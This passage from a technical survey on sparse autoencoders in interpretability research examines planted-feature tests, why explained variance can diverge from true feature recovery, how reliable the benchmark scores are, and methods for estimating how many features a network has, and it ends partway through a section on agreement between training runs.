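Trained SAEs do drift from the planted features in this way. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly.

They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other features each picked up some of the shared feature, but none of one another's features. When the correlations were negative, the same latents picked up a negative amount of the shared feature. Training therefore moved the SAE away from the correct solution, so a failure to find that solution can't explain the result.

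Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model because most topics rarely appear together in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The 50-feature test described earlier, with a true L0 of 11, compares how well a correct SAE and a trained SAE reconstruct the data. The correct SAE's encoder and decoder were set to the planted features. Limited to five active latents on average, it had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for an SAE trained at the same L0, in which every latent was a mixture of features. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE explained more variance than the correct one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, it explained more than twice as much, although its latents bore little resemblance to the planted features. Someone choosing between the two from a plot of explained variance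 against L0 would reject the correct SAE.

Some of this gap may come from the decoder bias rather than from mixing. The correct SAE had a decoder bias of zero, while the trained one could learn a bias that made up for the average contribution of the features it left out. But mixing still halves the error in the two-feature example, which has no biases.

### Detecting an L0 that is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require planted features. If each latent matches one feature, most latents should have almost no overlap with a typical input, because their features are absent. Mixed latents overlap with any input that contains part of the mixture. Their score, the nth decoder projection, measures this overlap:

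1. Take a batch of b inputs and subtract the decoder bias from each.
2. Compute the dot product of every input with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all these products together from largest to smallest, and take the one at position n × b.

In the 50-feature test, a correct SAE has about 11 large products per input and zeros elsewhere, so the score should be close to zero with n = 12. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0 values from 2 to 25, five at each value, and the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average cosine between pairs of latents also worked. Both metrics would detect the even tilt in the two-feature example, which raises the cosine between the latents from 0 to 0.80 and the overlap between a latent and an input without its feature from 0 to 0.45.

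The evidence from language models is less clear. On SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small models, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. But for one model the score was lowest at a higher L0, within a wide range where it changed little. For JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own firing threshold, the score rose little at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that one L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend the score mainly for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low, which they believe is a problem in most published SAEs because values below 100 are common.

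The planted features in these tests were perpendicular, and the SAEs had one latent for each. Real dictionaries probably have neither advantage. Features in superposition overlap even when every latent is correct, so the lowest possible score is above zero, and it's less certain that the score is lowest at the right L0.

### High explained variance with almost no recovery

An L0 that is too low can't explain the failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, because Korznikov and colleagues matched the SAEs' settings to the data. Their test has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features appear independently of one another, and each counts as recovered if some latent has a signed cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

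| Feature frequencies | Explained variance, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Features recovered by these three | Features recovered by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.67 | almost none | 99.9% |
| Very unequal | about 0.71 | 7–9% | 43% |

The 0.8 threshold is loose, so it isn't to blame for the low recovery.

Explained variance also has a high chance level in 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to any given vector has an average cosine of 0.35, so it explains about 12% of the vector. A greedy method can subtract this part, find the closest direction to what remains, and repeat. The gains shrink somewhat as the best directions are used up, but if each step explains 9% of the remainder, 20 steps would explain about 85%. By this rough estimate, a random dictionary could explain more variance than the three failing SAEs did if its latents were chosen well enough.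 An SAE's encoder would do worse than the greedy method because it chooses all its latents in one step. Still, an explained variance of 0.67 or 0.71 is not evidence of recovery at this size.

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize, but have not confirmed, that something similar happens in language models, with the encoder selecting from directions that stay close to random. After 5% of training, one SAE they trained on a small language model already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This led them to train the SAE described earlier, whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. It still explained 79% of the variance, and raising the minimum to 0.95 lowered this only to 69%.

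They also argue that correlated features would only make their synthetic test harder. That may be true if nothing else changes, but realistic data can be easier in other ways. Random directions as crowded as those in their test have an average absolute cosine of 0.36 with their closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. More overlap makes it easier to reconstruct data with the wrong directions.

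### Opposite rankings on SynthSAEBench

On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAE type with the best reconstruction was poor at recovery. At an L0 of 25, matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had the lowest F1 and the second-lowest MCC. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance but had the best F1 and MCC. The standard L1 SAE had the lowest MCC without reconstructing especially well, so the ranking by recovery wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking by reconstruction.

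A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and chooses its latents by the greedy method described above. This makes it good at reconstructing inputs from whatever directions it has, including wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. Every other type of SAE explained less variance, as one would expect on a harder problem. A higher chance level probably accounts for part of the matching pursuit SAE's increase. By the same rough calculation as before, 25 greedy steps through 4,096 random directions could explain up to about 35% of a vector in 768 dimensions, but up to about 70% in 256.

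The contrast between the matching pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs held up when the researchers varied how strongly features were correlated, how often they appeared and how deep the hierarchy was. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka, slightly lowered F1, and had a mixed effect on MCC. The higher explained variance and lower F1 fit the two-feature example, where an SAE reconstructs more accurately by mixing features that appear together.

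Reconstruction doesn't always part from recovery on this benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on it and got a very different result:

| SAE type | Explained variance, 20 active | MMCS, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | MMCS, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
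| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka has the worst recovery instead of the best. Explained variance ranks the eight SAEs in almost the same order as MMCS, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues cite the table as further evidence that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. The absolute values support this, since an explained variance of 0.89 goes with an MMCS of only about 0.49. But the SAE with the best reconstruction also has the best recovery.

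Both groups used the same synthetic data, so the reversal must come from how they trained or scored the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their 100-dimensional test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned theirs to the benchmark and added a loss term that reduced the number of dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. They also used only one latent for every four features. SAEs that narrow could not reach an MMCS of 0.825 over all the features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have either used wider SAEs or averaged over latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison also had no plain TopK SAE.

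TopK's success may not carry over to real activations. On a small language model, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored close to fully trained ones on standard benchmarks, and the same was true of other SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues therefore regard TopK's advantage on planted features as an artifact of their simple setup.

### Which benchmark scores track recovery?

Researchers also evaluate language-model SAEs with tasks that don't depend on reconstruction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested whether three of these scores track true recovery. He built versions of them for SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 trained SAEs, covering five types at seven L0 values:

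- Sparse probing, described earlier, measures how well a classifier can detect a feature from a few latents. Chanin also tried combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for four related features, then switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is high if only that classifier gets worse.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where a target feature always appears with an unrelated one. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unrelated feature and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

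The table shows the rank correlation of each score with MCC and F1. A value of 1 means the two scores rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. All tasks here use the 4,096 most common features, which an SAE of this width could in principle represent.

| Benchmark score | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
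| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Of the three, only sparse probing tracks MCC at every setting in the table. It also passed a control test on rarer features, which the SAEs had no room to represent. Its correlation with MCC on single rarer features was 0.01 to 0.23. TPP failed the control, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.75 on the rarer features, higher than on the common ones.

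With ten latents switched off, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although it otherwise looks reasonable at this setting. The perfect SAE had the planted directions as its decoder and their exact strengths as its activations. It probably scored lower because it represents the unwanted feature with one latent, so switching off ten also removes nine that represent something else. An SAE that spreads the feature over several latents loses fewer unrelated ones. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when 500 latents are switched off.

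Chanin then changed the synthetic data in three ways, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence than the perfect SAE's low score, because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and chance could account for much of the difference.

Even sparse probing is better for ranking trained SAEs than for showing that any of them has found real features. On a small language model, Chanin found that a random SAE had a probing accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a trained SAE with the same L0. Two other common scores could not be tested this way because they need real text or a real language model. One checks whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to, and the other, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can edit a single fact.

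Chanin didn't report how well reconstruction correlates with MCC or F1. He recommends it as a standard measure because it's very consistent. Across four quite different SAEs trained on a language model, the differences in explained variance were about 14 times as large as its fluctuations during training. For the best version of sparse probing, the ratio was between 5 and 7. When he trained four very similar types of Matryoshka SAE three times each, their order by explained variance was the same every time, while on nine of the 34 scores he examined, a different type came first in each run. But the results for matching pursuit suggest that explained variance would be a poor guide to recovery across different types of SAE, however consistently it ranks them.

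### What reconstruction can still show

Explained variance depends on the encoder and decoder working together, which many other scores don't test. Chanin made a control SAE by shuffling the decoder directions. Shuffling can't change MCC, and on a language model it left probing accuracy the same to within 0.001. But it made each latent add the wrong direction to the reconstruction, which would ruin explained variance. Explained variance would also penalize the latent from the previous section that pointed exactly along f4 but never fired.

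Low explained variance is informative when the SAE has as many latents as there are planted features and the same L0 as the data, because the planted directions with the true coefficients would then reconstruct noiseless data perfectly. The explained variance of 0.67 in the equal-frequency test of *Sanity Checks* was therefore already a sign of failure. That number alone isn't enough to tell whether the dictionary or the encoder failed, because an encoder can miss active features even when every direction is right.

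An SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly without finding the planted features, as Plascencia's SAEs did. Explained variance near 1 is therefore strong evidence of recovery only if the SAE is also as sparse as the planted coefficients and no wider than the planted dictionary. Rare features also affect the average so little that an SAE could miss many of them and still score close to 1.

In a planted-feature test, reconstruction is most useful for finding out why an SAE failed. The experimenter can compare the reconstruction errors of the trained and planted dictionaries at the same L0, using the best coefficients for each input in both. If the trained dictionary has the lower error, as in *Sparse but Wrong*, the training objective favours the wrong directions, and training for longer won't help. The SAE needs a different L0, more latents or a different objective. If the planted dictionary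 has the lower error, training missed a better solution, and a different starting point, optimizer or encoder might reach it.

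## Can dictionaries of different widths reveal the number of true features?

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the right width for its SAE is also unknown. In the 2022 interim report from Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed a way to estimate the number of features without planted ones. They trained SAEs of many widths on the same activations, measured how well each dictionary agreed with the wider ones, and looked for the width with the highest agreement.

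Their score is MMCS with the narrower dictionary in place of the planted features and the wider one in place of the learned dictionary. The team also varied the L1 penalty, so the scores form a grid of widths and penalties. The highest-scoring cell gives an estimate of the right width and penalty.

The argument is that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right". Two SAEs that have both found the true features must agree with each other, while two SAEs that have missed them will probably have missed them differently. For data with G planted features, the report works through four cases:

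- Both dictionaries have G latents. Each learns the planted features, and agreement is as high as it can be.
- The narrower dictionary has fewer than G latents. It learns combinations of features, or only the most common ones, and agreement is lower.
- The narrower dictionary has G latents and the wider one has more. The wider one also learns all the planted features, and its surplus latents die or become duplicates. The average runs over the narrower dictionary, so it ignores them, and agreement is again at its maximum.
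- Both dictionaries have more than G latents. The surplus latents of the narrower one have no counterpart in the wider one, and agreement falls.

Agreement should therefore rise until the narrower dictionary has G latents and then fall. It followed this pattern on the toy data with 512 planted features, and it peaked where MMCS with the planted features was also high. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* includes the same comparison.

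### A peak or an edge

An SAE that is too narrow will match a wider, correct one poorly if it blends features. But if it learns only the most common features and learns them exactly, agreement is perfect, because the wider SAE contains all of them.

The table shows how each outcome would affect the score. The scores are for 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, with each dictionary compared to a 4,096-latent dictionary that includes all 512 features. Dead surplus latents score at the chance level of about 0.22. The mixtures are equal blends of two or four features, treated as perpendicular.

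| Width | Learns common features first, surplus dies | Learns mixtures, surplus dies | Learns common features first, surplus duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Only the mixtures produce a peak in agreement. If the SAE learns common features first, agreement is flat up to 512 latents and then drops, so the best estimate is the last width before the drop. The width with the highest score is unreliable because scores are nearly tied at every width up to the right one, and small amounts of noise could determine which is highest.

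Trained SAEs do some of both. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, where feature frequencies were very unequal, SAEs recovered mostly the frequent features, while the narrow SAEs in *Feature Hedging* blended features that appeared together. The peak in Conjecture's data suggests that its narrow SAEs did not learn only clean copies of the common features.

The drop beyond 512 comes entirely from surplus latents that match nothing. If the experimenter leaves dead latents out of the average, the first two columns stay at 1.00 there. The number of live latents is then the better estimate of the number of true features, and it requires only one dictionary.

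### Agreement on the wrong answer

SAEs can be wrong in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. In the smaller experiment of Anders and colleagues, SAEs mostly learned one latent for each combination.

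Suppose every SAE with nine or more latents learns the nine combinations. If the six features are perpendicular, a "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with blue and with square. The correct dictionary of six therefore has an agreement of 0.71 with all the wider ones, while the dictionary of nine has an agreement of 1, so agreement peaks at nine even though there are only six true features.

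Agreement between dictionaries of different widths doesn't alone show that they found the true features, because the sparsity penalty can push both towards the same mixture of features.

### What moves the drop

Duplicates move the drop to larger widths or remove it, as the last column of the table shows. Conjecture's team expected the L1 penalty to remove most duplicates and keep the most accurate copy. Where it doesn't, agreement stays high at widths well beyond the true number of features.

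Feature splitting can raise or lower the estimate. A broad latent in a small SAE tends to become several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, *A is for Absorption* describes a "math" latent splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". If only the wider dictionary has split a latent, the two dictionaries agree less, even though the broad latent may have been a good description. If both have split it in the same way, agreement stays high and the estimate grows.

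Some features may also have no natural number of latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a data model in which one feature can occupy a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. If a feature's values lie on a circle, an SAE can cover the circle with 20 latents spaced 18 degrees apart, so that every point is within 9 degrees of a latent. Any latent on that circle from another dictionary then has a cosine similarity of at least 0.988 with its closest match. Adding latents brings the matches even closer, so counting features by agreement between dictionaries gives a higher and higher number where the data contain only one.

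The chance level also rises along the grid, because wider dictionaries can be compared only with still wider ones. The effect is small in 256 dimensions, but in 64 dimensions the chance level rises from about 0.32 for 128 latents to 0.46 for 8,192. This raises the scores of wider dictionaries and makes the drop harder to see. Rescaling each cell by its chance level would correct for this.

The sparsity penalty matters most. Conjecture's loss function divided it by the width, so an SAE with 4,096 latents needed a setting eight times as high as an SAE with 512 for the same effect. The toy replication compared dictionaries trained with the same nominal penalty, so it could compare a well-tuned narrow dictionary with a wide one whose penalty was far too weak. Some of their disagreement would then come from the penalty rather than the width.

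### From toy data to language models

Conjecture's team then applied the method to a language model with 31 million parameters. They trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on the 1,024-dimensional activations inside one of its layers. Agreement never passed about 0.4. The grid showed a faint ridge of higher scores, but the team couldn't tell whether the ridge ended within the widths they tried.

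An average of 0.4 is hard to interpret. If directions were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, the average expected by chance with 102,400 latents would be about 0.14. If some latents matched exactly and the rest only by chance, 0.4 would mean about 30% matched exactly. But activations at that point in the network are mostly positive, as the report notes, so learned directions may share a common component, and the chance level could be higher than 0.14.

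The report described two other ways to find the right settings. One was to look for a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss stayed nearly flat. On toy data this range coincided with good recovery, but the method was better at identifying the right penalty than the right width. The other was to count dead latents, which on toy data rarely appeared in SAEs with no more latents than planted features.

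The report's most quoted number came from the count of dead latents, not the agreement score. Even the widest SAEs on the language model had no dead latents, which the team called "very weak, tentative evidence" for more than 100,000 features. They compared this with the model's 256-dimensional residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers, which gives 400 features per dimension. But the SAEs were trained on 1,024-dimensional activations, for which the figure would be 100.

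In later comments on the report, Sharkey called the language model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. He thought dividing the penalty by the width was a mistake, since a wider SAE should face more total penalty if the number of features is fixed. He also regretted giving a specific number, because many readers took it more seriously than the caveats justified.

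The undertraining and the division of the penalty by the number of latents could each explain the absence of dead latents. Latents take time to die, and the division makes the penalty per unit of activation 200 times weaker at 102,400 latents than at 512, so it is less likely to kill them. The toy SAEs used the same division and still had dead latents when they were too wide, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

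*A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (April 2023) describes a second attempt on a much smaller model, whose activations had 64 dimensions. The language model's grids now looked much more like those for toy data. Sharkey and colleagues "very, very tentatively" estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension.

They also estimated by hand that about 600 features were easy to label. That number depends on the dictionary being labelled, so it may not be independent support. In the slides' sample of 31 latents, six are marked as certainly or possibly responding to several unrelated things. Others overlap, such as one that responds to units of time or distance and another that responds to small units of distance, which could be one feature or two. Ease of labelling doesn't identify one width either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable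 Features in Language Models* (2023) reports similar interpretability scores for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions.

### The two clusters

The average was part of the problem. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (June 2023) repeated the experiment on a model with 128-dimensional activations and removed the division by width, and then one penalty worked for a broad range of widths. The best cosines fell into the two clusters described earlier, near 1 and near 0.3. As the SAE got wider, both clusters gained latents, but the lower one grew faster, which pulled the average down.

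*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* looked more closely at six of these SAEs, with 256 to 8,192 latents. The cosines in the lower cluster had almost the same distribution as those between random dictionaries of the same sizes. This fits the calculated chance level of 0.33 for 8,192 latents in 128 dimensions. Whether a latent had a match tended not to depend on which wider dictionary it was compared with.

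More than 90% of the latents in the 256-latent SAE (at least 231) had a match in a wider dictionary, compared with less than 25% (fewer than 1,024) in the 4,096-latent SAE. Counting matches across widths is better than averaging agreement because surplus latents can't lower the count. If the only things SAEs found reliably were the true features, each found once, the count would rise to the true number of features and stop. In these SAEs, the count was still rising at the largest width that could be compared with a wider dictionary.

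A rising count doesn't prove that more features remain, since latents that split the same way in both dictionaries would add to it. An unmatched latent also isn't necessarily junk. The research update lists three explanations for the lower cluster: the latents could be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful features that the wider SAE happened to miss. It gives no evidence for choosing between them.

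In the small-transformer replication, more training raised agreement so slowly that full convergence looked doubtful, although the number of latents with a cosine above 0.9 grew noticeably. Even SAEs of equal width can differ greatly because of their random starting points. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that one pair of runs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. A fair test of width would first measure how well SAEs of the same width agree.

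Researchers seem to have lost interest in the method soon afterwards. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (October 2023) gives separate lists of how two teams that had built on Conjecture's report checked their SAEs on language models. Both lists include labelling latents and editing the model's activations, but neither includes agreement across widths. The post says its account of Anthropic's work may be incomplete.

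### Do wider SAEs keep finding features?

Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths, but they wanted to know whether a wider SAE finds new features or only finer versions of the old ones. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 small, and two trained on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, called SAE stitching, takes latents from a wider SAE and puts them into a narrower one:

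1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find its highest cosine with any latent in the narrower one.
2. If the cosine is below a threshold, call the latent novel and add it to the narrower SAE.
3. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent and swap it in for the latents it resembles.

The threshold was set at 0.7 for GPT-2 because adding latents below it mostly reduced the reconstruction error, while adding latents above it mostly increased the error by representing the same information twice. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. The number of latents counted as novel therefore depends on a threshold that changes from model to model.

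Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest latent in the narrower SAE was only about 0.3. The narrower SAE had therefore left some information out, as one would expect if agreement between dictionaries drops at a particular width. But some of the wider SAE's reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower one, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined them.

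To test whether an SAE's latents are combinations of simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. This meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 directions with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Einstein broke down into pieces that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

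Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary of indivisible features, and that users should choose a width to suit their task. They leave open whether indivisible features exist. The evidence is good that wider SAEs both add features and combine them, but it is weaker on whether a true set of features exists. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the pieces it found left out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A meta-SAE of a different width might also have found different pieces.

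The reconstruction error fell with every increase in width, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, with no sign of a natural stopping point. It fell even though the number of active latents stayed near 43 for all but the two smallest SAEs.

An L1 penalty rewards SAEs for continuing to use new latents, just as it favoured the diagonals in the experiment with colours and shapes. Suppose two perpendicular features appear with strengths a and b, with a larger than b. A spare latent halfway between them lowers the total activation from a + b to a + 0.41b without reducing accuracy. So the best solution for a wide SAE isn't the planted dictionary with dead surplus latents, as assumed in Conjecture's four cases.

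*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers the limit in which an SAE can have any number of latents. One of the best solutions then has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer latents are enough if several data points lie in the same direction from the bias, or if some lie so close to the bias that the penalty keeps every latent inactive on them. A stronger penalty enlarges this inactive region and so reduces the number of latents needed. The width at which splitting stops therefore depends on the penalty and the data points, and may be far from the number of planted features.

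Toy SAEs can still find the planted features because each combination is rare. If all features are equally common and five of 512 are present on average, a particular pair appears together in about one in 10,000 data points, so giving that pair its own latent would reduce the training loss very little. In a language model, many concepts appear together far more often than that.

### Counting dead and live latents

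The dead-latent count is the simplest alternative to cross-width agreement, since it needs no matching and no chance level. Conjecture's team called a latent dead if it had not fired during the last 500 training batches (128,000 data points) on toy data, or the last 3,000 (768,000 data points) on the language model. Among the toy SAEs trained with the strongest penalty, the widest one without dead latents had exactly 512 latents, the same as the number of planted features.

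The idea is still in use. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studies networks that outline structures in medical images. It treats a high share of dead latents as a sign that a dictionary is too large, and settles on 16 latents per dimension.

A sudden rise in dead latents can look like the edge of the true dictionary. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) gives the share of dead latents at four widths for a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. The live latents in this table follow from those shares:

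| Width | Dead | Live latents | Active in more than 1% of patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3% | 319 | 281 |
| 640 | 0.0% | 640 | 417 |
| 1,280 | 2.0% | 1,254 | 469 |
| 2,560 | 23.5% | 1,958 | 524 |

Different measures give defensible estimates of the number of features that differ by a factor of four. The share of dead latents jumps between widths of 1,280 and 2,560, which might suggest that the network has somewhat more than 1,280 features. The widest SAE, however, has 700 more live latents than the next widest. The number of latents active in over 1% of records has nearly levelled off at about 500.

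The count of live latents doesn't level off in *ELROND* (2026) either. *ELROND* trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from an image generator, all for the concept "monster", and counted a latent as live if it fired on at least one gradient. The narrowest SAE had 1,497 live latents out of 2,048, and the widest had 9,228 out of 65,536. Each doubling of the width multiplied the live count by 1.41 to 1.49, so the count grew roughly with the square root of the width. *ELROND* chose the narrowest SAE as the most efficient, reasoning that extra capacity mostly goes unused. The share of latents that were live did fall as the width grew, but the widest SAE still had six times as many live latents as the narrowest.

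Dead latents also don't set an upper limit on the number of features. More than a quarter of the latents in ELROND's narrowest SAE were dead, yet wider SAEs had thousands more live latents.

Training decisions also change the count. In the 2023 comparison, Anthropic restarted its dead latents at intervals and trained on 8 billion tokens, while the other team did not restart them and trained on 10 million. Many later SAEs add a loss term that revives dead latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used such a term and found that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never finished. The amount of data needed to get 90% of latents firing followed an approximate power law that shifted with width. An SAE would therefore have seemed too wide if its training had stopped early, but not if it had continued for longer.

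Latents that almost never fire are a further complication. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), no latent was dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, and the post describes these as all being the same feature. Counting dead latents would therefore have suggested that the full dictionary was useful, when more than half of it was one feature repeated. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the share of latents in use measures how much of the dictionary the SAE uses, and that matching those latents to features takes further evidence.

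Width can also mislead in the other direction. In Chen and colleagues' theory and simulations, the width needed to recover every planted feature grew exponentially as one property of the features became less favourable, and could far exceed the number of features. An SAE with exactly one latent per feature may then miss many of them, and SAEs wider than the true number of features will keep finding more.

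### Effective features

A softer count gives less weight to latents that are rarely active. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over a dataset. Their number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares. F equals the number of latents when all are equally active and is close to 1 when one latent has nearly all the activation.

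In the four-feature example, with the encoder and inputs described earlier, the shares of d1 to d4 are 0.22, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.22, which gives an F of 3.96. This is very close to the true count of four even though the dictionary duplicates f1 and merges f2 with f3, because the extra latent for f1 makes up for the missing one.

F is also lower than the true number of features when some account for more of the activation than others. A perfect dictionary with two features, one of which accounts for 90% of the activation, has an F of 1.38. Bereska and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure how many channels a network would need to carry its features without interference, not to count concepts. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fired but F was 5,600.

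Their main test used 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five dimensions. F computed from an SAE's activations correlated at 0.94 with F computed from the toy network's own weights. So the SAE preserved F well, but the test didn't compare F with the number of planted features.

They also tried SAEs of many widths on a network trained on simple logic tasks. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. They take the levelling off as a sign that F measures the network's structure. But F levels off only when the penalty is in the right range, so someone who doesn't know that range can't be sure of the count. They recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, and warn that its absolute value depends on the SAE.

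### Description length

The problem of choosing a dictionary's size predates SAEs. Chen, Swersky and colleagues (2010), in *Sparsity priors and boosting for learning localized distributed feature representations*, proposed a method that learns a sparse coding model's structure as well as its parameters. A common principle for such choices is minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest encoding of the data.

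*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this to SAEs. To send one activation vector, a sender must specify which latents are active and how strongly. With B bits for each strength and D latents to choose from, this takes at most

description length = L0 · (B + log₂ D)

The paper compares SAEs with the same reconstruction error and prefers the one with the shortest description. A wider dictionary usually lowers L0, but each active latent takes more bits to identify, so an intermediate width can give the shortest description.

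On data like Conjecture's, the formula would give the right width. With B = 7, encoding five active latents out of 512 takes 80 bits. An SAE with 4,096 latents that still used five would take 95 bits, and it would need an L0 below 4.2 to take fewer than 80.

But when features always come in pairs, the formula also gives a lower total for combinations than for the individual features. In the example with three colours and three shapes, all at strength 1, six latents with two active take 19 bits, while nine with one active take 10. With ten colours and ten shapes, the 20 planted features take 23 bits and the 100 combinations take 14. Doubling the width adds only one bit for each active latent, so a much larger dictionary can take fewer bits in total if it saves even one activation.

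One remedy is to penalize the use of each latent. To the usual error and L1 penalty, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds each direction's largest coefficient across the data. A direction that is never used adds nothing to the loss, so the method can choose the size of its dictionary during training. The paper interprets the extra term as a penalty for adding a new element to the model.

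However, the charge applies once per direction, whereas the L1 penalty applies to every data point. For the three colours and three shapes, the six planted directions have a total charge of 6 and an L1 penalty of 2 per data point. The nine combinations have a total charge of 12.7 and an L1 penalty of 1.41 per data point. If both terms have a weight of 1, the combinations have the lower combined penalty once there are 12 data points. The charge can keep the dictionary at six directions only if its weight grows with the size of the dataset, and the experimenter has to choose that weight without knowing the number of features it is supposed to reveal.

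## Does agreement between training runs show recovery?

Song and colleagues propose comparing dictionaries from different training runs as a stand-in for measuring recovery on real networks, where nobody knows the true features. They train the same SAE several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and compute the MCC between the decoder directions of each pair of runs. From here on, "agreement" means this score, and "recovery" means the MCC between a learned dictionary and the planted features.

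The idea is that a true feature should turn up in every run, while a latent that appears in only one run is probably an artefact of its starting weights. Agreement is also useful in its own right, because labelling latents takes a lot of work that researchers have to repeat if the next run produces different ones.

### Shared mistakes and surplus latents

Two runs can agree because they make the same mistakes. The dictionary in the four-feature example has a recovery of 0.727. The table compares it with three possible second runs:

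| Second run | Recovery of the second run | Agreement with the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same four directions | 0.727 | 1.000 |
| The planted features | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| f2, f3, 0.98 f3 + 0.20 f4, (f1 + f4) / 1.414 | 0.727 | 0.454 |

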